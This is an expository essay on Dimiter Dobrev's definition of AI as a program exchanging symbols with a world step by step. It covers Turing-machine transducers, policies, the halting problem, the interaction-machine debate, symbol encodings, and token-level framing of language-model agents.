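# Defining an AI as a program that exchanges symbols with an environment step by step

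## The definition and where it comes from

Researchers have no agreed definition of artificial intelligence (AI). In one family of formal definitions, an AI is a program that exchanges symbols with an environment step by step, and its intelligence depends on how well it does there. Dimiter Dobrev, a mathematician at the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences in Sofia, gave one of the shortest versions. Dobrev (2004), in *A Definition of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from three assumptions:

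1. An AI is a program.
2. An AI is a "step device". On every step it takes in one symbol from a finite set and puts out one symbol from a finite set.
3. An AI is in some environment, which supplies the incoming symbol, receives the outgoing one and changes under its influence. Dobrev calls this environment the world. It can be natural or artificial.

After that he needs one sentence. AI is a program that "in an arbitrary world will cope not worse than a human".

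Noughts and crosses is a small environment of this kind. The program has nine output symbols, one for each square. When it outputs a symbol, say the one for the centre, the environment returns either the square the opponent takes or a symbol for victory, loss or draw. The response depends on the program's moves, and when one game ends, another begins.

The three assumptions don't require the program to play well. A program that emits the centre square at every step forever, legal or not, meets all of them. Dobrev (2013) calls such a program "dead" in *Comparison between the two definitions of AI*. The assumptions establish only what kind of thing an AI is, so the rest of the definition depends on what "cope" and "arbitrary" mean. Dobrev gives "cope" a meaning by marking some input symbols as good and others as bad. He limits "arbitrary" to worlds that are not too complicated for a human and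 in which any single mistake can be repaired.

### Four concepts behind the assumptions

In mathematics, an alphabet is a finite set of symbols. The nine squares above form an alphabet, and so do the digits 0 and 1. In Dobrev's earliest version, the device received *n* bits and output *m* bits at each step. This is equivalent to using alphabets, since *n* bits can represent 2ⁿ different symbols. He calls the two alphabets Σ and Ω in his papers, but swaps the letters between 2005 and 2022. Here, A is the alphabet of symbols a program can output, and O is the alphabet of symbols it can receive.

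A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape with one symbol in each cell, a head that looks at one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A fixed table governs everything it does. For each combination of current state and symbol under the head, the table gives the next state, the symbol to write in place of the old one, and the direction in which the head moves. In the notation of Dobrev (2005), in *Formal Definition of AI*, the table is a function

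F: P × Δ → P × Δ × {Left, Right},

where P is the set of internal states and Δ is the alphabet of the tape. A machine whose table reads "in state p, on seeing 0, write 1, move right and stay in p" turns a row of zeros into a row of ones. Longer tables can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, given enough tape and time. This is what "program" means in Dobrev's formal version, with a modification that lets the machine exchange symbols with a world as it runs. Strictly speaking, a program is a piece of text and does nothing until a computer runs it. Dobrev points this out himself and then uses "program", "device" and "robot" for the same thing.

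Church's thesis, named after the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a program can model every calculating device. Mathematicians generally accept it, though nobody can prove it because "calculating device" is an informal notion. Dobrev bases his first assumption on it. If an intelligent device calculates its outputs, then some program produces the same outputs, so anyone looking for AI need only search among programs. The thesis doesn't show that intelligence is calculation. Dobrev applies the thesis to the AI but leaves open whether the world is computable, because he thinks no experiment could settle that.

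An internal state is whatever a machine carries over from one step to the next. A turnstile has two, locked and unlocked, and a push opens it only if somebody has put in a coin. In Dobrev's definition, both the program and the world have internal states. The program's state can hold what it has learned, and the world's state can include much that the program never receives as input.

### What Dobrev held against the Turing test

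Dobrev first proposed the definition in a popular magazine in November 2000. His doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence* (Dobrev, 2022), reprints the article in English. He opens the article by asking whether anyone needs to know what AI is, and answers that people who look for AI without a definition are like the alchemists, who sought the philosopher's stone with hardly any idea of what it was.

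The best-known definition at the time was the Turing test, which Turing proposed in 1950. As Dobrev describes it, something behind a curtain talks with us, and if we can't tell it from a human being, it is AI. He objected that the test isn't formal, because the verdict depends on a person's impression of a conversation. He also objected that it mixes knowledge with intelligence, because nobody can hold a conversation without language and general knowledge that take years to acquire.

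Dobrev thinks the Turing test makes AI researchers' job harder because it requires an educated mind, when they should be defining the mind before its education. He compares it to defining a computer without separating the hardware from the software. A computer would then be a box that shows windows and buttons when you switch it on, includes some nice games and can play films. An engineer working from that definition would have a much harder job, because it describes something far more complicated than a Turing machine.

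This is why he says that a newborn baby is already an intellect. He uses the word to mean "a thing that knows nothing but it can learn", though he writes that most people picture a university professor when they hear it. A program that met his definition would fail the Turing test at first because it could produce only baby talk. It would need teachers to encourage it with the good symbols and punish it with the bad ones.

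The baby is a less exact example than the bare computer. Dobrev himself wrote in 2013 that humans are born with some knowledge, such as the instinct that pain is bad and pleasure is good. The definition therefore describes an idealised newborn, and "knows nothing" is not literally true of humans. I don't think this damages the distinction, which needs only a difference between what a system starts with and what it learns later.

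Dobrev later worked out how the two definitions relate. He considers a world whose inhabitants dislike robots and give low scores to anything they recognise as one. They can judge only by the symbols the program emits, so a program that copes there as well as a human has to act like a human, which is Turing's imitation game. Any program that meets Dobrev's definition should therefore pass the Turing test after some training. One objection is that the inhabitants might spot the robot while it is still learning and give it low scores from then on. Dobrev replies that he has excluded such worlds because they contain a mistake that can't be repaired, and his argument depends heavily on that exclusion.

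He is less clear about the reverse direction. He doubts that every program that passes the Turing test could learn to do well in an arbitrary world, because a candidate in the test has to hide any ability beyond a human's. He considers the two definitions equivalent if the rules forbid the examiner to penalize excessive intelligence. On this account, much of the disagreement with Turing is about whether to examine the candidate before or after its education.

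Dobrev offered his definition as a "formal definition of AI" in *Discussion in comp.ai.philosophy*, a newsgroup thread that began on 24 November 2000. Within two weeks, a reader who signed as radoslavn called it interesting but objected that an AI can't be a step device if the world isn't discrete. In 2004, Professor Dimiter Skordev told Dobrev that the definition was "not formal, at all". The plainest difficulty is the word "human", because people differ and no formula specifies how well a human copes. Dobrev accepted the criticism, and his formal version of 2005 replaces the human with a numerical pass mark over a fixed set of test worlds.

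### Who published what, and when

The three assumptions are older than Dobrev's article. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, computer scientists at Berkeley and Cornell, set out nearly the same scheme in 1995 in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Their agent receives percepts and performs actions at successive time points. Their environment has the same four parts as Dobrev's world: a set of states, a starting state, a rule for the next state and a filter that determines what the agent perceives. They called their treatment "fairly standard" and referred readers to *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, a 1987 textbook by Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson. Russell and Subramanian were interested in finding the best program that a given machine can run in the time available.

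José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado approached the subject as a problem of measurement. In a February 1998 conference paper, they proposed a formal definition of intelligence based on a variant of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Hernández-Orallo's tests from that period resemble IQ tests, with series as exercises, but a formal theory determines which exercises are used.

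In April 2000, seven months before Dobrev's magazine article, Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined the agent scheme with a mathematical theory of prediction. The paper models the agent and its computable environment as two Turing machines. In each cycle, the agent writes an output, the environment reads it and writes an input, and the agent reads that input. Part of the input is a credit, and the agent's task is to collect as much credit as possible. Like Russell and Subramanian, Hutter was modest about the scheme. Where the agent knows the probabilities that govern its environment, he wrote, "There is nothing remarkable or new here", only the essence of sequential decision theory. His new step was to handle an unknown environment by weighting all computable environments according to their simplicity. The resulting ideal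 agent, which no computer can run exactly, later became known as AIXI.

The vocabulary differs from author to author, though the exchange is the same:

| | Russell and Subramanian | Hutter | Dobrev |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the program emits | action | output | letter from Ω |
| What the program receives | percept | input, including credit | letter from Σ |
| One exchange | time step | cycle | step |
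| The other side | environment | environment | world |

Dobrev's article appeared in Bulgarian in *PC Magazine Bulgaria*, and a second one followed there in February 2001. The academic versions appeared in 2005: *A Definition of Artificial Intelligence*, dated January 2004, in the journal *Mathematica Balkanica*, and *Formal Definition of AI* in *Information Theories & Applications*.

A dispute over priority followed. In 2006 Hutter and Shane Legg published *A formal measure of machine intelligence*, which rates an agent by its success across many computable environments. Dobrev read it as an attempt to generalise his own definitions. In his 2013 comparison he complained that "our Swiss colleagues have failed to quote the Bulgarian primary source" and listed six "striking mistakes" in their paper. But the same article praises Legg and Hutter as the first to acknowledge his definitions. Its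 reference list includes three of their joint papers, from 2005 to 2007, but not Hutter's solo paper from 2000.

Dobrev withdrew the charge nine years later, in *The AI Definition and a Program Which Satisfies this Definition* (Dobrev, 2022). He apologises to both men for an "unfair allegation" and explains that, once he had read Hutter's 2000 paper carefully, he saw that Hutter had published the main concepts well before him. Hutter did publish first, months before the magazine article and about five years before the formal papers. Dobrev now traces the formal definition to Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado, and says that Hutter improved it substantially and that his own work improves it further. His thesis still lists the one-sentence informal definition among his contributions.

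The 2022 version no longer mentions a human. It defines AI as a computable policy that comes sufficiently close to the best possible one, where a policy is a rule that gives an output for every possible history of exchanged symbols. Dobrev claims that his definition improves on those of his predecessors because it doesn't use fixed constants to limit the complexity of the world or the length of the program's life, and because it doesn't depend on the language used to describe the world. Both claims need some caution, since Hutter had already presented his theory as "parameterless", and Dobrev says that he supposes the definition is independent of language but can't prove it. The *Serdica Journal of Computing* published the paper, *The AI Definition and a Program Which Satisfies This Definition* (Dobrev, 2025), on 11 June 2025 with the same abstract as the 2022 version.

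## A program that must answer at every step

Computer scientists ordinarily use a Turing machine to calculate a function. Someone writes the whole input on the tape, the machine runs, and if it halts, the tape holds the result. A machine that adds two numbers works like this and stops once it has the sum. A program that plays noughts and crosses can't work this way, because the opponent's second move depends on the program's first, so nobody can write the whole input on the tape in advance.

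Dobrev therefore needs a transducer, a machine that keeps turning a stream of inputs into a stream of outputs. The word "program" is slightly misleading here, as Dobrev admitted in 2013, because in the theory of programs it is usually associated with a function that takes its data once and returns one answer. His 2005 paper makes one change to the standard machine to turn it into a transducer.

### Small steps and big steps

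The tape alphabet in Dobrev's construction contains every symbol in A and O, a symbol λ for an empty cell, and some extra working symbols. The machine starts in state p₀ on an empty tape and follows its table in the usual way. Each use of the table is a small step, and each exchange with the world is a big step. Everywhere else in the definition, "step" means a big step.

A big step ends whenever a small step returns the machine to p₀. The symbol the machine wrote in that small step is its output to the world. That small step also moves the head one cell left or right, and the world's reply then replaces whatever is in the new cell. The next small step begins by reading that reply.

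Suppose the table has the entry "in state p₃, on reading λ, write *move*, go right and enter p₀". The world receives "move" and returns "food", which appears one cell to the right. The machine then continues from p₀ with its head on "food".

The reply overwrites the symbol in the cell, so a careful programmer moves the head to a free cell before each exchange to avoid losing stored data. The machine is in the same state, p₀, at every exchange, and that state therefore carries no information from one big step to the next. Anything the program has learned must be on the tape. This AI's "internal state", in the broad sense of the term, consists of the tape's contents and the position of the head.

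The number of small steps inside a big step has to be finite, but Dobrev sets no upper limit. He considers adding one to exclude programs that work by trying an astronomical number of combinations. He notes that he would then have to limit the working symbols too, since a machine with a larger alphabet can do the same work in fewer steps. He leaves out both limits because he isn't concerned with efficiency. He measures time in big steps, and the world doesn't change until the program gives its output, so a program that calculates for a century before each output has the same lifetime as one that answers at once.

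### Two programs, P1 and P2

In this example, the output alphabet A consists of "stay" and "move", and the input alphabet O consists of "blank" and "food". The input "blank" means that there is no food at this step. It is a different symbol from λ, the empty cell. Program P1 always moves. Program P2 moves first, then stays whenever the last input was "food" and moves whenever it was "blank".

Both programs are simple enough to write as finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of states and no tape. Here each state has its own output, and the input determines the next state.

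| Program | State | Output | Next state after "blank" | Next state after "food" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | M (start) | move | M | M |
| P2 | M (start) | move | M | S |
| P2 | S | stay | M | S |

If the world sends "food", "food", "blank", P1 emits move, move, move, move, while P2 emits move, stay, stay, move. Which does better depends on the world and on a reward, which the three assumptions don't include.

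In Dobrev's construction, each program needs only the state p₀. P1's table has the same instruction for every symbol, which is to write "move", go right and return to p₀. P2's table has that instruction for λ and "blank", but for "food" it has "stay" in place of "move". P2 needs one state instead of two because the last input is on the tape, under the head. Every small step is also a big step, and the head always moves to a fresh cell, so the replies never destroy anything.

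Neither program needs unlimited memory. A program that stays whenever "food" has outnumbered "blank" so far does, because the difference between the two counts can exceed any fixed number of states. This is a reason to define programs as Turing machines instead of finite-state machines.

### Two ways to hang

Dobrev assumes that the AI never hangs, and he distinguishes two ways it could. The first is a missing instruction in the table. If someone deletes the "food" line from P2's table, the program runs normally until the first "food" arrives and then stops. The programmer can easily prevent this by filling every gap with a harmless entry, such as "write *stay*, go right, return to p₀".

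The second way is an endless calculation. The machine keeps making small steps and never returns to p₀, so the world never gets another output. Sometimes this is obvious from the table, for example when a state sends the head to the right forever. But a program might search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture before it gives its first output. If the conjecture is true, the program hangs, and nobody can know in advance whether it will hang without settling the conjecture.

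No general test can detect this second kind of hanging. This follows from Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will halt on an arbitrary input. If a program T could always do this correctly, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses T to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. D then loops forever if T's answer is "halts", and halts if T's answer is "doesn't halt". When D is given its own text, either answer from T is wrong, so T can't exist.

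The result also applies to step devices. For any ordinary program and its input, we can build a device that runs the program to the end before its first output and then emits "stay" forever. The device hangs exactly when the program fails to halt, so a general test for hanging would solve the halting problem. Dobrev doesn't give this argument. He writes only that "we cannot check this characteristic", referring to the Turing machines he uses as test worlds.

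If a world machine makes more than 800 small steps without completing a big step, Dobrev interrupts it and counts the game as a draw. In *The IQ of Artificial Intelligence* (Dobrev, 2018), the limit is 1,000 steps, and the program receives a signal that its move was incorrect. A similar cut-off for the AI would guarantee an output at every step, but it would also interrupt some slow programs that would have answered correctly. In 2005 Dobrev preferred to assume that the AI doesn't hang.

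People can prove that particular programs never hang, even though the halting problem rules out a single method that works for every program. P1 and P2, for example, can't hang because they return to p₀ after every small step. But the assumption that a program never hangs doesn't ensure that it answers within a practical amount of time. Dobrev describes a program that compares every possible strategy in every test world before its first move. It is easy to write and never hangs, but he likens it to a perfect chess program that wouldn't make its first move before the end of the universe.

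### The program and the policy

Another program could calculate a thousand digits of π before each output and then emit "move", just as P1 does. It would have a longer table than P1 and take many more small steps, but the environment would receive the same outputs from both, so the two programs have the same policy.

Russell and Subramanian separate program from policy with two definitions. They call a policy an agent function and write it as

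f: Oᵗ → A,

where Oᵗ stands for the possible sequences of inputs up to time t. They describe the agent function as "an entirely abstract entity". It determines which action follows which inputs, and it includes nothing about how anyone works that out.

Their second definition covers the working out. An architecture M is a machine that runs a program for one time step:

M: L × I × O → I × A.

L is the set of programs that the machine M can run, and I is the set of its internal states. At each time step, M takes the program, the current internal state and the newest input, and produces an action and a new internal state, which it uses at the next step. The program has access to earlier inputs only through the internal state, and its actions can't depend on inputs that haven't arrived. Running a program on M against every possible sequence of inputs yields one agent function, which Russell and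 Subramanian say the program implements.

A program can't hang in the same way here, because the architecture carries out only a finite number of instructions in each time step. If the program hasn't chosen an action by then, the agent takes a null action or repeats its last one. A program stuck in an endless loop therefore still implements an agent function, though perhaps one that produces only null actions. P1's slow twin may implement a different agent function from P1, because null actions may appear while it is working on π. For Dobrev, who counts only big steps, the two have the same policy. The difference matters when answers can come too late, which is why Russell and Subramanian separate feasible agent functions from merely computable ones.

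If one program implements a policy, infinitely many do, because one can always add states to a Turing machine that it never enters (Dobrev, 2018). No general procedure can decide whether two Turing machines perform the same computation, and so none can decide whether two programs have the same policy. Cockshott and Michaelson (2007) list this among the consequences of the halting problem in *Are there new models of computation*.

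### Why Dobrev changed the definition

In 2005 Dobrev defined AI as a program. The test worlds were programs too, and he warned readers that the two weren't playing against each other, since the AI's success or failure makes no difference to the world. In 2018 he redefined AI as a strategy, his earlier word for a policy. One reason he gives is that his old version had "two programs playing against each other, which is somewhat perplexing". In the new version, a program (the world) faces a strategy (the AI). An AI program is then any program that carries out an AI strategy for the first 1,000 games. The definition doesn't determine what the program does afterwards, though he hopes it will go on behaving intelligently.

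The 2018 paper still describes some of the device's internals. A strategy depends on the whole life so far, so a device that is only a strategy would have to remember everything. Dobrev wants to allow for devices that forget, so he also writes the device as a function with internal states. It takes the current state, the latest reward and observation, and the set of moves just found to be incorrect, and it returns an action and a new state. Apart from the incorrect moves, this is Russell and Subramanian's architecture with one program built in.

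By 2022 the wording is "computable policy", and the word "computable" has become necessary. A strategy for at most 1,000 games of at most 1,000 moves is finite, so some program can always carry it out, if only by looking up each answer in a huge list. The 2022 definition has no such limits, and Dobrev finds that the best policy is then uncomputable, meaning that no program can carry it out, so he asks only for a computable policy close to it.

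Defining AI in terms of policies is cleaner, but it ignores efficiency. Two programs that give the same answers have the same policy, so they count as equally intelligent even if one answers in a second and the other in a billion years. Dobrev called this a problem in 2013, observing that an "infinitely inefficient program" satisfies both of his definitions. In his 2022 paper, he accepts it. He describes the program he presents there as practically unusable and leaves it to others to turn it into one that runs in real time.

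### Counting policies

With two outputs, two inputs and three steps, it is possible to count every policy. The program emits its first output before it has received anything. Its second output can depend on one input, and its third on two. This gives 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations in which the program has to produce an output:

| Inputs so far | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | move | move |
| blank | move | move |
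| food | move | stay |
| blank, blank | move | move |
| blank, food | move | stay |
| food, blank | move | move |
| food, food | move | stay |

A policy is one way of filling in a column. Each of the seven rows has two choices, so there are 2⁷ = 128 policies. P1 and P2 carry out two of them. The input that arrives after the third output doesn't affect this number because no later output can depend on it.

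The number of situations and policies depends on whether the percept or the action comes first. In Russell and Subramanian's scheme, the agent receives a percept before its first action, so the same alphabets and three steps give 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 situations and 16,384 policies.

A history contains both inputs and outputs, but the table lists only inputs because a fixed policy and its inputs together determine the outputs. Dobrev's 2022 definition instead assigns an action to every possible history, including those the policy would never produce, such as one in which P1 stayed. This gives 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 situations and 2²¹, or 2,097,152, policies, which still produce only 128 different behaviours in actual play.

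In general, for n steps with the output first, the number of policies is

|A| raised to the power 1 + |O| + |O|² + … + |O|ⁿ⁻¹,

where |A| and |O| are the sizes of the two alphabets. With two symbols in each alphabet and ten steps, the exponent is 1,023, and the number of policies has 308 digits. Trying them all to find the best one is hopeless long before the worlds become interesting.

If life never ends, there are infinitely many policies, and more of them than there are programs. A program is a finite text, so we can list all programs from shortest to longest. No list can contain every policy, because for any list we can construct a policy that, when every input is "blank", differs from the first policy on the list at step 1, from the second at step 2, and so on. The word "computable" therefore excludes nearly all policies, since no program carries them out.

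### Does interaction go beyond Turing machines?

Dobrev looks for AI among programs because he accepts Church's thesis. Peter Wegner (1997), a computer scientist at Brown University, argued in *Why Interaction Is More Powerful Than Algorithms* that the thesis "breaks down" once computing includes interaction. If he were right, Dobrev's first assumption would be doubtful, because an AI interacts at every step.

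Wegner starts from the fact that an ordinary Turing machine can't interact with the outside world while it computes. He calls a Turing machine with added input and output actions an "interaction machine", a description that fits Dobrev's transducer. He claims that the behaviour of such machines can't be reduced to that of Turing machines. His formal evidence is that no finite tape can hold the input stream, because an adversary in the environment can always add to whatever is written on the tape.

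His favourite example is a machine that only repeats its input. He considers even this machine more powerful than a Turing machine because it can mimic any Turing machine and any stream from the environment. He compares it to a person who knows no chess but can win half the games against two masters by playing both at once and copying each one's moves on the other's board.

In one of the first replies, *Why Church's thesis still holds*, Prasse and Rittgen (1998) objected that Wegner's definition of computability differs markedly from the classical one. Church's thesis concerns which functions a machine can calculate, and interaction machines don't calculate any function that Turing machines can't.

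In their reply to a later paper by Wegner and Eugene Eberbach, Cockshott and Michaelson imagine a computer that learns from a teacher at a keyboard while a paper tape records every keystroke. When the computer reaches the end of its working life, someone feeds the tape to an identical computer with the same initial program. The second computer goes through the same states and produces the same outputs, so Cockshott and Michaelson regard the difference between live input and tape input as trivial.

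This argument is convincing for a run that is already over, but less so for a live exchange, where the teacher reacts to what the computer does and the tape doesn't exist yet. Cockshott and Michaelson's other argument is better on this point. They take a Turing machine with separate input, output and working tapes, and replace every jump to its halting state with a jump to its starting state. The machine then reads more input and continues with its working tape intact. In their view it is "still a classic TM, but a non-terminating one". Dobrev's return to p₀ is nearly the same modification.

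The idea of a policy gives a simpler answer to Wegner's formal argument. At any step, the history is finite and fits on a tape. An ordinary Turing machine can take that history as its input, calculate the next output and halt. At the next step, it can start again with a slightly longer history. Wegner is right that no finite tape holds the entire stream, but the machine needs only the history so far to calculate each output.

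P2 shows what is wrong with the example of the repeating machine. After its first move, P2 only translates its input, "food" into "stay" and "blank" into "move". If the world sends an uncomputable sequence of symbols, P2 emits an uncomputable sequence too, which no isolated Turing machine could do. The uncomputability comes from the world, because P2's policy is still the same small table.

Cockshott and Michaelson similarly grant that Wegner's distinction has some practical validity, to the extent that it parallels the difference between a computer that receives outside input and one that doesn't. They consider a computer with a startup chip of 2¹⁹ bits and an empty disk. Without outside input, the disk and the output together can hold at most one bit more information than the chip, however long the computer runs. With outside input, they can hold more. On this view, interaction gives a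 program information that it couldn't have produced alone, which matters a great deal for learning, but it doesn't give the program a new power to calculate.

Scott Aaronson was less patient in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, where he imagines someone who spends a decade arguing that Church's thesis fails because Turing machines can't toast bread. The obvious reply is to connect the machine to a toaster, and he thinks the same reply answers the objection that Turing machines can't communicate. He adds that theorists have modelled interaction whenever they needed to, as in interactive proofs and cryptographic protocols.

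The discussion under his post contains a more careful version of the complaint. Vijay D'Silva accepts that Turing machines can simulate every interactive formalism, but he finds them inconvenient for research on interaction because the details of encoding obscure the interesting questions. Aaronson agrees that Turing machines don't capture some aspects of computation well. Another commenter, Neel Krishnaswami, points out that different models of computation are not equivalent when the inputs are themselves functions. This doesn't affect Dobrev's program, whose inputs are single symbols from a finite alphabet.

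Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin continued the argument in a paper for the centenary of Turing's birth, reporting that interaction machines can accept arbitrary languages, where a language is any set of strings over an alphabet. There are more such sets than there are finite programs, so a finite program can't be the source of the extra power. The result therefore doesn't weaken Church's thesis for an AI that is a program by definition. Wegner's other complaint, that Turing machines can't represent the passage of time, is harder to dismiss, because Dobrev's transducer has an order of events but no clock.

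## What a finite alphabet of symbols can carry

The alphabets A and O are both finite. In principle, this hardly limits a program that should cope in an arbitrary world, because one symbol can stand for anything a computer can store. A finite alphabet can be as large as we like, and a long message can also arrive as a sequence of symbols from a small alphabet.

The assumption doesn't require the world to be discrete, though a newsgroup reader who signed as radoslavn worried that it did. Dobrev's world can have infinitely many internal states, as long as the program receives one of finitely many symbols at each step.

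Finiteness also makes the mathematics easier. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, assumes a finite set of outputs so that a best output always exists. If a program could instead output any whole number n from 1 upwards, and its reward were 1 − 1/n, there would be no best output, because a larger number would always earn a higher reward.

### A picture as one symbol or as 4,096

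A picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 pixels. With 16 possible colours for each pixel, there are 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible pictures. If O contains a symbol for each of them, the program receives the whole picture in one step. The definition permits this alphabet, even though its size is a number with 4,933 digits.

O could instead contain just 16 symbols, one for each colour, and the picture would arrive pixel by pixel over 4,096 steps. The picture would still carry 16,384 bits, but the program must emit a symbol at every step, even when it has received only part of the picture. If it emits "move" and gets back the first pixel of the new view, it has to emit 4,095 more symbols to get the remaining pixels before it can respond to the whole picture.

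These outputs are filler, and the world has to ignore them. If it treated each one as a move, the scene would change before the picture was complete. The world also has to keep track of which pixel comes next. Changing the alphabet therefore also changes the world, and the program has to learn how the new world works.

The drawback of the huge alphabet is that a Turing machine's table needs an instruction for every symbol the machine might read, and nobody could write a table for 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ symbols. Hutter avoids both problems by letting each input be a string of binary digits, which he calls a word. No word is the beginning of another, so the machine can tell where each one ends. It reads the digits one at a time within a single cycle and emits nothing until it has read the whole word. The picture then counts as one symbol in the exchange, and the machine's table only has to handle 0s and 1s.

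### The smallest alphabets

In his 2005 paper, Dobrev also requires A to have at least two symbols, because a program with only one possible output has no choice to make and can't influence the world.

O must have at least five symbols. Life in this version is a series of games, and three of the symbols (victory, loss and draw) mark the end of a game. The program needs at least two others during play, because with only one it would receive the same symbol at every step until the game ended. Dobrev calls such a game "blind". In the example of P1 and P2, "blank" and "food" would be enough for these two.

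The minimum of five input symbols comes from Dobrev's way of scoring games. Two symbols could carry the same information, since three binary digits give eight combinations, but each exchange would then take three steps, two of them with filler outputs. In the 2022 version, which has no games, Dobrev gives a special meaning to only two observations, good and bad, which supply the reward.

### What an encoding costs the learner

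Hutter writes that large enough input and output spaces "serve every need", and gives strings of length 2³² as an example. He adds that a general interface gives a program more to learn. A program that learns noughts and crosses through a camera and a monitor must also learn to see and draw, while one with nine output symbols, one for each square, only has to learn the game.

The general case is difficult at the scale he has in mind. His agent's input and output together take about 65,000 bits per cycle, and its life lasts up to 2³² cycles, or about four billion. There are vastly more possible inputs than cycles, so the agent will rarely receive the same input twice. To learn anything, it has to treat different inputs as similar, but an alphabet is only a set and doesn't specify which symbols are alike.

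Dobrev (2013), in *Giving the AI definition a form suitable for the engineer*, illustrates this with numbers. Someone who has learned the digits from 0 to 9 can relearn them in a different order without much trouble. Reversing the two digits in the numbers from 0 to 99 isn't a serious problem either. But if we shuffle those hundred numbers arbitrarily, so that counting goes 38, 12, 76 and so on, learning to count becomes hard because the pattern is gone, even though in theory the shuffled numbers carry the same information.

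He therefore recommends giving the program structured input and output. In his example, the program plays noughts and crosses but sees only one square at a time. An earlier version encoded the content of a square in two bits and the six possible actions in three. In the new version, one input has three values (empty, cross and nought), and the output has four parts: vertical movement, horizontal movement, placing a cross and asking for a new game. The output alphabet is still finite, with 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 possible symbols.

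The structured version helps when the program looks for rules. One rule is that a player can't put a cross in a square that isn't empty. The structured version expresses this with three conditions, "the square isn't empty", "the program places a cross" and "the move is incorrect", while the version in bits needs six. A program that tries short rules first will find this one sooner in the structured version.

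Dobrev also reserves two symbols that make the exchange easier to understand. Undef means that a value is unknown, for example because a sensor has failed, and the program may receive the missing value a few steps later. Nothing means that nothing is happening. It is the natural filler output, and Dobrev suggests that a program should start by emitting it to see what the world does. As an input, Nothing can also carry information, as when someone asleep in a noisy room wakes up because the noise stops.

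Dobrev's *Language for Description of Worlds* (2020) describes a chess world in which the program again sees one square at a time. The program can move its gaze in four directions, lift a piece, put it down, or do nothing in either of two ways. Dobrev encodes these eight actions with four symbols by dividing the steps into groups of three. The first step in each group moves the gaze horizontally, the second moves it vertically, and the third lifts or drops a piece.

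Nobody tells the program about this rhythm, so it has to discover that the same symbol has different effects at different steps. Dobrev says the encoding simplifies the world because it replaces eight actions with four. That is doubtful, since he also says the rhythm would be far harder to find without the clue that at every third step at least one of "lift" and "drop" is impossible. The pixel-by-pixel picture has a rhythm of 4,096 steps, and vertically adjacent pixels arrive 64 steps apart.

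### Incorrect moves

A fixed output alphabet usually contains symbols that aren't allowed at every moment. For example, a chess program might try to move a knight like a queen. In Dobrev's early papers, the world could respond to an incorrect move with a bad score, such as by counting the game as lost. By 2013 he thought it was a mistake to penalize incorrect moves, because they can be useful experiments, as when people feel their way along a wall in the dark by deliberately trying to push their hands where they can't go.

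He therefore specifies that an incorrect move leaves the world unchanged and that the program receives only a signal that the move was incorrect. The program may not try the same move again until it has made a correct one. He also assumes that at least one correct move always exists, so a program with a finite number k of outputs will find one after at most k − 1 failures. With infinitely many outputs, it might fail forever.

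Incorrect moves don't count as steps. The history records the set of incorrect moves the program tried between an input and the next correct output. Dobrev considered having the world list all the correct moves at every step, but with k outputs there are 2ᵏ possible lists, or about 69 billion for the 36 outputs above.

*Event-Driven Models* (2019), another of Dobrev's papers, describes an equivalent model without the special treatment, in which every move is correct and some moves produce an extra observation, "bad". This makes the program's task harder. It doesn't know that a failed attempt changes nothing, so it will try the same bad move twice and look for patterns in its own failures. Dobrev prefers to have the program "born with some knowledge" about incorrect moves. This departs slightly from the idea of an intellect that knows nothing, and it shows that the choice of interface can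 give the program knowledge before its first step.

### What rounding loses

A digital picture is already finite, but a temperature varies continuously. Suppose a thermometer covers the range from 0 to 40 degrees and O has 16 symbols for its readings. Each symbol then covers 2.5 degrees, and the program receives the same symbol at 10.5 degrees as at 12. If something important happens when the temperature reaches 11 degrees, the program can't tell exactly when that is. Doubling the number of symbols halves the width of each interval, so a large enough finite alphabet can achieve any precision short of exactness.

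Dobrev distinguishes between whole numbers and real numbers. A finite alphabet can't have a symbol for each of the infinitely many whole numbers, but a long enough row of digits can express any one of them. Most real numbers have no finite description, so no finite row of symbols can express them. Dobrev proposes reasoning about real numbers in theory and using ordinary 64-bit computer numbers in practice, just as people reason about Turing machines with endless tapes and then use computers with limited memory.

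Rounding numbers to symbols can also remove their order. A program can't tell from the symbols alone that the one for 10 to 12.5 degrees is closer to the one for 12.5 to 15 than to the one for 37.5 to 40. Dobrev wants the program to assume that larger numbers mean more of something and that small changes rarely matter. The format has to supply that assumption because the alphabet doesn't contain it.

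The losses are larger when someone shrinks the data to suit a particular program. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (2024) converts pictures into text for language models. It divides a section of 512 by 512 pixels into blocks of 16 by 16 and replaces each block with a digit from 0 to 9 for the proportion of black pixels, which gives 32 lines of 32 digits. A block with one vertical black line gets the same digit as a block with one horizontal line, so no calculation can recover the line's direction from that digit alone.

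### Tokens and turns

A large language model takes a text and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary, so the vocabulary is a finite alphabet. In a language-model agent, the model can also write commands for tools such as a search engine. Other software runs the commands and adds the results to the text.

Researchers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which successful behaviour earns a reward. They usually describe the exchange as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. To do this, they have to decide what counts as one action.

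A symbol can be a single token. *SeeUPO* (2026) describes a token-level scheme in which the state is the question plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. While the model is writing a response, the environment contributes almost nothing, since each new state is the old text with one token added. This reverses the case of an image sent pixel by pixel, because the program now sends the long message in small symbols and the environment would have to send filler symbols in return.

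When the model calls a tool, the result arrives as a block of tokens. A program that strictly exchanged one symbol at each step would have to emit a filler output for each token in the block. According to *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), training software commonly adds the block to the text all at once instead, and leaves those tokens out when it calculates how to adjust the model.

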